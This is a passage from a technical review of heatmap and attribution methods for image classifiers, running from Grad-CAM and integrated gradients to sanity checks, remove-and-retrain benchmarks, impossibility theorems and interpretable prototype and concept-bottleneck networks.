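| CAM on InceptionV1 | Labels only | 42.9% |
| Saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues | Labels only | 46.4% |

Zhou and colleagues emphasised how close their 37.1% was to AlexNet's 34.2%. That comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it was, since InceptionV1 was a better network than AlexNet and reached 26.7% when trained with boxes.

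Selvaraju and colleagues, at Virginia Tech and Georgia Tech, removed the need for retraining. Their method, Grad-CAM, uses gradients in place of the weights w_k. For each channel A^k of the last convolutional layer, it computes how much the class score y^c would change with the activation at each position, and averages this over all Z positions:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y^c / ∂A^k_ij.

The map is then

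L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k).

Suppose two channels on a 2 by 2 grid have activations [[1, 0], [0, 2]] and [[0, 3], [0, 0]], with averaged gradients of 0.5 and −1. The weighted sum is [[0.5, −3], [0, 1]]. The ReLU sets the negative value to zero, giving [[0.5, 0], [0, 1]], so the map marks the top left and, more strongly, the bottom right. In a network with Zhou and colleagues' structure, α_k equals w_k, and the two methods differ only in the ReLU.

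The ReLU keeps the map on the chosen class, since strong evidence against one class is often evidence for another object. It also hides the evidence against the chosen class. If the network in this example has Zhou and colleagues' structure, its score for the class is 0.5 − 3 + 0 + 1 = −1.5, yet the finished map shows only support. Selvaraju and colleagues showed something similar when they imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier from Oxford, gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. Grad-CAM's maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the right animals. The researchers counted this as robustness, but it also means that a sensible-looking map for a label doesn't show that the network gave that label a high probability.

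Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. On the localisation task with VGG-16, it did about as well as CAM without losing classification accuracy. Its localisation error was 56.5% for the single best guess, against 57.2% for CAM and 61.1% for the saliency map. With five guesses, CAM was slightly ahead, at 45.1% against 46.4%.

The maps are coarse, though. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has a 14 by 14 grid, which is enough to locate a cat but not to show that its stripes led to the label "tiger cat". Selvaraju and colleagues therefore multiplied the enlarged map by the guided backpropagation picture and called the result Guided Grad-CAM. They tested this version on workers from a website for small paid tasks.

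In one study, 43 workers saw pictures made from photographs that contained two kinds of object, and had to say which of the two each picture was meant to explain. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% of the time with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would give about 50%, so guided backpropagation did no better than chance and Guided Grad-CAM did modestly better. In another study, 54 workers compared explanations from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet for photographs that both had classified correctly. They rated VGG-16's reliability relative to AlexNet's on a scale from −2 to 2. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation, so guided backpropagation alone gave workers most of the ability to pick the better network.

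In a more practical demonstration, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It got 82% right on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM's maps highlighted faces and hair. The researchers checked the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures the same, accuracy rose to 90%.

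Bau notes that averaging the gradient over the whole grid has no simple theoretical justification, and many variants change this step. *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (Pham, 2023) describes several. Grad-CAM++ weights the gradients differently by position, which helps when a photograph contains several objects of the same kind. Score-CAM uses no gradients. It turns each channel into a mask for the photograph and runs the network on the masked photograph to get a score, so it needs one run per channel and is far slower.

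### Sharing out the score

CAM divides the score exactly among the cells of a coarse grid, but other researchers wanted to divide it among individual pixels. This is easy for a classifier that is a weighted sum, because each pixel contributes its weight times its value. The obvious extension to a deep network is to multiply each pixel's gradient by its value. The result depends on the photograph, which answers Fong and Vedaldi's objection. But the method doesn't help with saturation, because a pixel with a gradient of zero still gets a score of zero.

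Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed passing the score itself backwards through the network. Most of the group worked in Berlin, at the Technical University and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute. Each unit gets a share of the score, its *relevance* R, and divides it among the units that fed into it. The total has to stay the same in every layer:

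f(x) = … = Σ R (layer l + 1) = Σ R (layer l) = … = Σ R (pixels).

This conservation rule allows many ways of dividing the relevance. The basic one is in proportion to what each lower unit i sent to the higher unit k, which is its activation a_i times the connecting weight w_ik:

R_i←k = R_k × a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk.

Suppose a unit with a relevance of 3 received 4 from one unit and −1 from another. It passes 3 × 4/3 = 4 to the first and 3 × (−1)/3 = −1 to the second. The shares add up to 3, and the negative one represents evidence against the class, which Grad-CAM would discard. Bach and colleagues stress that conservation alone doesn't make an explanation meaningful. Dividing the relevance in proportion to absolute size would give shares of 2.4 and 0.6, which also add up to 3 but make both units appear to support the class.

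The basic formula becomes unstable when the inputs nearly cancel. If a unit has a relevance of 1 and receives inputs of 4 and −3.9, it passes on 40 and −39. A common remedy is to add a small number ε to the size of the denominator. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which applied relevance propagation to classifiers of tissue images, used ε = 1 for the final layer. With that value, the shares in this example shrink to about 3.6 and −3.5. They add up to only 0.09 instead of 1, so the formula is more stable but no longer conserves most of the relevance.

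In a ReLU network without constant terms, relevance propagation with the ε rule reduces to the gradient times the input, which makes the method look less distinctive. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists this as a known result.

DeepLIFT, which Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues at Stanford published in 2017, deals with saturation by comparing the photograph with a *baseline*, a reference input such as an all-black picture. It runs the network on both and records how much each unit's activation differs. On the backward pass, it replaces the gradient of each ReLU with the change in its output divided by the change in its input. This ratio covers the whole change from baseline to photograph, so it doesn't become zero just because the function is flat at the photograph's value.

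Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, approached the problem from the other side. Working at Google, they had concluded that experiments couldn't tell a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network or from the side effects of altering pictures. They decided instead to write down properties that any method ought to have, and then to look for a method that had them. The main ones are:

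- *Sensitivity:* if the input and the baseline differ in a single value and the outputs differ, that value gets a non-zero attribution.
- *Implementation invariance:* two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, however they compute it.
- *Completeness:* the attributions add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline.

The gradient lacks sensitivity. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If x changes from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2, the output changes from 0 to 1. Since x is the only input, it must have caused the change. But the gradient at 2 is 0, so a gradient map gives x no credit.

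*Integrated gradients* is their solution. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα.

For the function above, four evenly spaced points along the line are enough:

| x | f(x) | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 0 |
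| 1.75 | 1 | 0 |

The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so x gets an attribution of 1, the whole change in the output. For real networks, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations were enough. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that this many computations bring the approximation within 5%.

DeepLIFT also gives 1 here. The ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 while its output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that DeepLIFT and relevance propagation violate implementation invariance. Two small networks with inputs a and b illustrate the problem for DeepLIFT:

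F = ReLU(ReLU(a) − 1 − ReLU(b)) and G = ReLU(ReLU(a − 1) − ReLU(b)).

F and G give the same output for every a and b. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (3, 1), both outputs go from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT's basic rule assigns 1.5 to a and −0.5 to b in F, but 2 and −1 in G. Integrated gradients assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in both. Whether this difference is a fault in DeepLIFT depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how a particular network reaches its answer could reasonably want different explanations for networks that reach it differently.

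The Google researchers also argued that their method was the natural choice. They cited a theorem from the economics of cost sharing that only methods that integrate along some path have completeness, implementation invariance and two further properties. Among single paths, only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It proves four replacement results, each showing that integrated gradients is the only method with a particular set of properties. The method's claim to uniqueness therefore depends on accepting one of these sets.

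Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington published SHAP in 2017. It is based on the *Shapley value*, an older rule from game theory for sharing credit. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with its average effect when added. In the two-dog photograph, whichever dog is added first raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 and the other has no effect, so each gets 0.4.

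The Shapley value can disagree with integrated gradients even on simple functions. One example is min(a, b), the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to a, because a is the smaller number all along the line from baseline to input. The Shapley value gives each number 0.5, because the output rises only when both have been raised from zero. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective. Their stronger objection was the amount of computation the Shapley value requires. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so even a single order takes 10,000 runs, and there are far too many orders to try them all. SHAP therefore relies on approximations for images, and Bau considers it best suited to models with few inputs.

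### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP all explain a classifier's score for a photograph relative to a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested using a black picture as the baseline for object recognition, and advised developers to check that its score is close to zero. But baselines that pass this check can give opposite explanations.

The toy network from the first section is an example. Its score of 1.4 is twice the drop in brightness from the second pixel to the third. A picture of uniform brightness has a score of 0, whatever the brightness, so black, white and mid-grey are all acceptable baselines. Integrated gradients gives:

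| Pixel | Value | From black | From mid-grey | From white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | +1.6 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

With a black baseline, the bright pixel is responsible for the score and the dark one counts slightly against it. With a white baseline, the roles are reversed. Every column satisfies completeness and none is a mistake, because the network responds to the contrast between the two pixels, and the baseline determines which of them counts as the change. The formula also multiplies by the difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline a completely black pixel always gets zero, even if the network recognised a black beetle by its colour.

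Covering methods face a similar choice about what to put in place of the regions they hide. LIME uses grey, RISE uses black, and Fong and Vedaldi use a blur. In 2019, *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* called how to choose a baseline an open research question. Sarpong and Commey still list several common options, including the average input, a blurred copy of the picture, and random samples from the training data. They conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices behind a published heatmap.

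### Averaging out the noise

Integrated gradients averages over pictures between the baseline and the photograph. *SmoothGrad* averages over pictures in the photograph's immediate surroundings. Daniel Smilkov and colleagues at Google, in *SmoothGrad* (2017), made n copies of a photograph, added different random noise to each, computed a gradient map for every copy and took the mean:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise), with the noise drawn from a normal distribution N(0, σ²).

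Fluctuations that differ from copy to copy tend to cancel, while a pixel that matters in most copies stays bright. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the maps were sharpest when σ was 10–20% of the range between the picture's darkest and brightest values. The method requires one gradient computation per copy.

SmoothGrad can be combined with other methods, because its averaging works on any map that uses gradients. Smilkov and colleagues applied it to integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, and judged that it made both more visually coherent. They also found that training a network on noisy pictures made its gradient maps cleaner, and that combining this training with SmoothGrad gave the cleanest maps.

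Some of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad's heatmaps comes from the method itself. Pixel values have a fixed range, and adding noise to a very bright or very dark pixel can push it outside that range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) estimates that out-of-range values account for as much as 12.6% of what SmoothGrad samples, and adjusts the added noise to avoid them.

### Vision transformers, and what people use now

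All these methods date from the time of convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, keeps a list of activations for each patch, and updates each list using information from the other patches. Occlusion, LIME and RISE work on transformers unchanged because they need only the model's output. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad need only the gradient with respect to the pixels, which can also be computed for a transformer.

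Grad-CAM needs a grid of channels. Researchers can make one by putting the patches back in their original positions and treating each entry in their lists of activations as a channel. A 224-pixel picture cut into 16-pixel patches gives a 14 by 14 grid, the same size as in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. But each cell corresponds less closely to its place in the picture, because by the last layers a patch's activations may carry information from anywhere in the picture.

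Relevance propagation needed new rules because attention multiplies activations by other activations, whereas a convolution multiplies them by fixed weights. Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf of Tel Aviv University published a set in 2020. Researchers can also display the attention weights themselves, which show how strongly each patch draws on every other. But the network computes the same attention weights whichever label is being explained, so on their own they can't show why it preferred one label to another.

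*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions ViT-CX and Grad-ECLIP as recent methods for particular transformer designs. Its own method returns to covering the picture. Like earlier methods of this kind, it divides the picture into regions and reveals them one by one, each time choosing the region that helps the classification most. Trying every remaining region at every step takes 1,275 evaluations for 50 regions, and doubling the number of regions roughly quadruples that figure. PhaseWin drops unpromising regions early, so the number of evaluations grows only in proportion to the number of regions. Gu and colleagues tested it on a vision transformer and on convolutional networks, and found that it ordered the regions almost as well as the full search.

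The older methods are still standard. In 2024 Bau thought integrated gradients was probably the most widespread method based on pixel gradients, and described Grad-CAM as simple, fast and widely used. Captum, a free software library from Facebook, makes it easy to try several of the older methods on the same picture. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanations for object detectors, presents RISE as a method for any vision model. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey opens with six examples of the field's methods, all published by 2017: integrated gradients, SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM, relevance propagation and DeepLIFT.

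## Do the heatmaps show what the network computes?

Nobody knows the correct heatmap for a real photograph. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues pointed out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that anyone who already knew which pixels mattered to a network would not need to estimate their importance. Inventors of attribution methods therefore mostly judged their heatmaps by eye, or checked whether the bright area fell on the object.

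A picture can do well on both counts even if no network produced it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared heatmaps from popular methods with the output of an edge detector, a fixed filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. Some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to the filter's output. From 2017, researchers, many of them at Google, developed tests that don't require knowing the right answer.

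### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared two networks that do the same thing. The first classified handwritten digits, with pixels running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For the second, they subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0, and adjusted the network to compensate. A first-layer unit computes w · x + b. If every input shifts by m, changing the constant from b to b − w · m cancels the shift exactly:

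w · (x + m) + b − w · m = w · x + b.

The two networks therefore have the same weights, outputs and gradients, and Kindermans and colleagues argued that their heatmaps should match too. Gradient maps and guided backpropagation gave matching heatmaps, but multiplying the gradient by the input did not. For example, a black pixel with a gradient of 2 gets 2 × 0 = 0 in the first network and 2 × (−1) = −2 in the second. Relevance propagation also gave different maps. Integrated gradients gave different maps when the baseline was all zeros, which means a black picture in the first network and a white one in the second, but matching maps when the baseline was black in both.

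The researchers then used shifts that varied from pixel to pixel. When they added a checkerboard to every input, a checkerboard appeared in the heatmaps from integrated gradients, even with the black baseline. They also designed a shift that put a hand-drawn cat into a heatmap.

These demonstrations are weaker evidence against integrated gradients than they seem, because the fault is in the rule for choosing a baseline. If the baseline shifts together with the photograph, the method gives the same map as before, since the formula uses only the difference between the two. Passing the test doesn't prove much either. Guided backpropagation passed because it uses only the weights and the pattern of active units, which are identical in the two networks.

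### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that if a heatmap explains what a network has learned, destroying what it learned should change the heatmap. They took a trained Inception v3, a successor to InceptionV1, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, from the class scores down towards the pixels. After each step they recomputed the heatmap for the same photograph and compared it with the original. They also randomised each layer on its own and repeated the tests on smaller networks that classified digits or pictures of clothing.

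The gradient map and Grad-CAM changed as the weights were randomised, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change even when the whole network was random.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how the researchers measured similarity. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the outline stayed visible after they randomised many blocks. The rank correlation with the original map was also high if they ignored the signs, but if they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Random weights scramble the signs, but multiplying by the photograph keeps its outline in the map. The effect is extreme on a handwritten digit, because the background pixels are zero and so stay zero in the map whatever the gradient is.

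In the other test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. It could do this only by memorising them, and on new pictures it did no better than chance. The researchers then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

| Method | Constant shift of the input | Randomised weights | Shuffled labels |
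|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Same map | Map changes | Map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Same map | Map stays the same | Still highlights most of the digit |
| Gradient times input | Map changes | Outline stays, signs change | Outline stays, signs change |
| Integrated gradients | Depends on the baseline | Outline stays, signs change | Outline stays, signs change |
| Grad-CAM | Not tested | Map changes | Map changes |

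*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a review, counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing.

Even a correct gradient can resemble an edge map. Adebayo and colleagues showed why with a network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over the picture, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the surrounding ReLUs are on. In a uniform region they are all in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge the states differ, so the edge stands out even if the filter is random. So crisp outlines in a heatmap are not evidence that the network learned anything about the object.

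### Why guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what guided backpropagation does in a network with one layer of random filters. A unit is active only if the dot product of its filter w and the image patch y beneath it is positive (w · y > 0). The random filters average to zero overall, but the filters of the active units average to a vector in the direction of the patch, because their components in other directions cancel.

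For example, if a two-pixel patch is (1, 0) and the four filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), only the first two filters are active. Their average is (1, 0), which is the patch itself.

Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation add up the active filters, each multiplied by the weight V from its unit to the class score. In a random network V averages zero, so the plain gradient is noise. Guided backpropagation blocks negative signals, which replaces V with max(V, 0). If V is normally distributed with standard deviation c, max(V, 0) has a positive average of c/√(2π). The filters therefore no longer cancel, and their sum approaches the image patch. Doing this at every position rebuilds the photograph, regardless of which class the method is supposed to explain.

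The deconvnet adds up all the filters, including inactive ones, so in this network it produces noise. With max-pooling it behaves more like guided backpropagation, because the recorded positions of the maxima mostly belong to units that were active.

Nie and colleagues confirmed these predictions on a photograph of a tabby cat. With 256 random filters, guided backpropagation gave a recognisable cat and the other two methods gave noise. Adding max-pooling made the deconvnet's picture recognisable as well. The filters had to be small. A network of 70,000 units that each received the whole photograph gave a worse picture than 64 small filters did, even though its photograph was smaller.

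The researchers compared a trained VGG-16's maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 photographs. The gradient maps differed between the two classes much more than the maps from guided backpropagation or the deconvnet did. The researchers also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the other two barely changed.

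Training has some effect on guided backpropagation. The random VGG-16 reproduced every detail of the photograph, but the trained one left out much of the background because its convolutional layers had learned to ignore some kinds of patch. The heatmap shows what gets through those layers, which is not the same as what decided the class.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld argued that the outcome of the weight test depends on the task. If a photograph contains one prominent object, the maps of a trained and a random network may both highlight it. Similar maps therefore don't necessarily mean that the method is insensitive to the weights.

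Yona and Greenfeld therefore built pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good map should highlight a different object for each network. Plain and guided backpropagation both did this, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. They concluded that the test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), which applies a version of the test to time series, notes that the pair did not reject the idea of sanity checks.

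This result is compatible with Nie and colleagues' work. A network trained only to name digits may learn filters that ignore the shapes, and guided backpropagation would then leave them out of the heatmap. The heatmap could still fail to show why the network chose "3" over "8".

Other replies concerned the multiplication by the input. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) computed integrated gradients and DeepLIFT without this step and found that both then responded to randomised weights. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient times input and relevance propagation so that much of the original outline disappeared when the weights were random. But passing is only a minimum requirement, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also produce a new map for every set of weights.

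The choice of similarity measure still matters on newer networks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the weight test on a transformer designed to be easier to interpret. Randomising the transformer's final classification layer reduced the rank correlation between the old and new maps more steeply than the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. A report that a method "passed" therefore means little unless it names the similarity measure.

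### Removing pixels and retraining

A more direct test is to delete the pixels that a heatmap marks as most important and see how much accuracy falls. But networks do badly on mutilated pictures whichever pixels are deleted. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to about 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the fall had come from the pictures being unfamiliar rather than from lost information.

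Their benchmark, *remove and retrain* (ROAR), therefore deletes the top-ranked pixels from the training and test pictures, then trains five new networks from scratch for each setting. If the deleted pixels carried information that the new networks can't find elsewhere, accuracy falls.

The first test used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 useless inputs first. Without retraining, deleting inputs in this order quickly reduced accuracy, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone.

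These are the results on ImageNet after deleting the top 90% of pixels. A lower accuracy means a better score for the method.

| Ranking of the pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Random | 63.53% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 11.09% |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 10.41% |

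The three basic methods did worse than random deletion, and ordinary SmoothGrad was no better. On a set of bird photographs, networks retrained without the 90% of pixels it ranked highest still reached 65.02% accuracy, compared with 66.65% on the full pictures. Two related methods did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradient maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

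The basic methods did poorly partly because of how the benchmark handled signs. It ranked pixels from the most positive value to the most negative, so a pixel with a large negative gradient counted as unimportant. Simonyan and colleagues had ignored the sign in their saliency maps. When Hooker and colleagues removed it by squaring the values before ranking them, the basic methods did slightly better than random. That is still a weak result, but "worse than random" overstates the case against saliency maps as people normally use them.

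The success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared is also open to question. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to delete whole objects, while the other methods deleted pixels scattered over the picture. A new network can partly fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels, but it can't recover a missing object. Song, Cha and Seo measured the effect in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) by deleting half of each bird photograph without using a heatmap. Accuracy after retraining was 70.99% when they deleted random pixels and 28.15% when they deleted one random rectangle.

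They then blurred existing heatmaps before running the benchmark. Blurring a map can't add information about the network, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had found a similar effect on smaller pictures, where smoothing the maps from its own method raised their scores to match Grad-CAM's.

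Song and colleagues also proved that a map can get the best possible score while ignoring the network. Suppose every picture has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the left-hand one. A map that always marks the left-hand pixel gets a perfect score, because deleting that pixel destroys all information about the label. It gets the same score for a badly trained network that relies on the right-hand pixel. Remove and retrain measures whether the marked pixels are informative about the label, but a network may not use the most informative ones.

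### What a complete map can't tell its user

Integrated gradients and SHAP have mathematical guarantees, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that two of these guarantees, completeness and linearity, don't help with the questions people usually ask. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the change in score from the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

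Suppose a user wants to know whether slightly increasing an input would raise or lower the score. Two networks, each with a single input x, show the difficulty. Both score 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and 1 at the actual input, x = 2.

- Network A rises steadily from 0 to 1, so increasing x a little further raises the score.
- Network B rises to 2 at x = 1 and then falls, so increasing x a little further lowers the score.

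Completeness forces any such method to give x an attribution of 1 in both networks, so the user can't tell from this number which way the score would move. Bilodeau and colleagues use linearity to build similar pairs with many inputs.

Their theorem covers any test that relies only on such an attribution to choose between two descriptions of how the network behaves near a picture. Let the specificity be the lowest probability of accepting the first description when it is true, over all networks that fit it, and the sensitivity the lowest probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Then

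specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, which already meets this limit. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient for sufficiently small changes, because the gradient gives the exact slope at the picture and doesn't depend on a distant baseline.

This is a worst-case result. It shows only that the user will fail on some pair of networks, and networks trained on real data might rarely behave like that pair. To address this objection, Bilodeau and colleagues first considered the simple functions axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random, and showed that the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time under their conditions. They also tested trained networks. On image data, integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing, but so were the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME. The image tests concerned individual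 pixels, though, and people who look at a heatmap usually care about regions. The researchers advised deciding on a precise question and then answering it by running the network repeatedly on altered inputs.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, on rankings of correlated inputs. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, equally good models can rely on different ones. A ranking that puts one above the other must then either change from model to model or be wrong about some of them. The proof checker Lean has verified the main proof. The worked examples are decision-tree and linear models, but the limit could also apply to image heatmaps, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

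### Finding faults with heatmaps

Despite these problems, heatmaps have exposed real faults. The best-known case is in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), by Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues in Berlin. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues. The researchers used relevance propagation to study a classifier, of an older kind than deep networks, that recognised horses in a standard photo collection. They found that on some photographs it relied on a copyright tag in the corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection carried such a tag.

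The heatmap alone would have been weak evidence, especially as relevance propagation is one of the methods whose maps can still show the picture's outline when the weights are random, but the researchers also edited the photographs. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it classified the picture as a horse. They then used an automatic method to group large numbers of heatmaps by similarity, so that a person could inspect a few typical patterns instead of thousands of maps, and one group consisted of maps centred on the tag.

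In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and other colleagues tested whether heatmaps would reveal such a fault to users who didn't know what to look for. They planted artificial cues in training pictures and confirmed that the networks relied on them. The explanations they tested, including heatmaps, were ineffective for these users. A blurred background was especially hard to detect because it gives a heatmap no separate object to mark. Heatmaps also sometimes pointed to a cue when the network did not rely on it.

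The horse tag was an unusually easy case because it was small, visible, always in a similar place and obviously irrelevant to horses. A heatmap can suggest a fault of this kind, but a clean-looking set of heatmaps is poor evidence that a network has no faults.

### Do heatmaps help people?

Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with wolves and huskies had suggested that explanations help people notice a bad classifier. Larger studies were less encouraging when the fault was less obvious. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Julien Colin and colleagues tested whether heatmaps helped 1,150 people predict a classifier's answers on new pictures. The maps helped when the classifier relied on a simple background cue, but not when people had to understand its mistakes on ImageNet.

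Giang Nguyen, Daeyoung Kim and Anh Nguyen (2021) gave people a classifier's answer and asked them to accept or reject it. Similar pictures from the training set helped people more than heatmaps did. On the difficult task of identifying dog breeds, people with heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone.

Sunnie Kim and colleagues found one possible reason in *HIVE* (2022), a study with nearly 1,000 participants. Explanations made people more inclined to trust an answer even when it was wrong. A heatmap that highlights the animal's head looks reasonable whether or not the network has named the right breed.

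These studies measure whether a heatmap is useful, and a faithful map can be useless if people can't interpret it. It is also a mistake to treat a map's agreement with people as a sign that it is faithful. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, compared heatmaps with recordings of where people looked in chest X-rays and in pictures of birds and faces. This comparison shows whether a network and a person appear to use the same regions. A faithful map of the horse classifier would have scored badly, since few people look at the copyright tag to identify a horse.

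### Networks built to be interpretable

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, drew a more radical conclusion in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argued that an explanation that matched a model on every input would be equivalent to the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user can't tell where. She also objected that a heatmap shows where the relevant pixels are but not what the network did with them. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look much alike.

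Her alternative is to build models that people can follow directly. She rejected the common assumption that such models must be less accurate. Many problems can be solved by a large number of different models with nearly the same accuracy, and she argued that some of them are likely to be interpretable.

Rudin and her colleagues applied this to images with a *prototype network*, which they published in 2019 as *This Looks Like That*. It compares patches of a photograph with stored patches from training pictures, such as the head of a particular kind of bird. The score for class c is

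S_c = Σ w_cj × (the highest similarity between prototype j and any patch of the photograph),

where the sum runs over all the prototypes and w_cj is the weight that connects prototype j to class c. The explanation lists the prototypes, their similarities and their weights, and these are the numbers the network actually used to compute the score.

A *concept bottleneck network*, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described in 2020, first predicts concepts that people have named, such as the colour of a bird's wing. It then predicts the species from those concepts alone. An expert who sees that the network has got the wing colour wrong can correct it, and the network then recalculates the species. In experiments on birds and knee X-rays, these networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones.

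Both designs shift part of the problem elsewhere. A prototype network measures similarity between activations in a deep convolutional network, which may not match the similarity a person sees. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) showed that compressing a picture, which people hardly notice, could change the measured similarities substantially. Participants in *HIVE* also often disagreed with prototype networks about which patches were similar. And the network has to produce a heatmap to show which pixels form a matching patch, which raises the same question of faithfulness.

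Concept bottleneck networks need training pictures labelled with every concept, which is expensive. The concept values can also carry hidden information. If the network outputs 0.61 for "grey wing" on one species and 0.64 on another, the final layer can use the difference to tell the species apart, even though the difference has nothing to do with how grey the wing is. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) called this leakage.

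One reply to Rudin's main argument is that an explanation can be incomplete without being false. "Hiding the dog's face lowers the probability of this label" is true if a test confirms it, even though it doesn't describe the rest of the network. Her argument is strongest against explanations that people treat as the whole reason for a decision.

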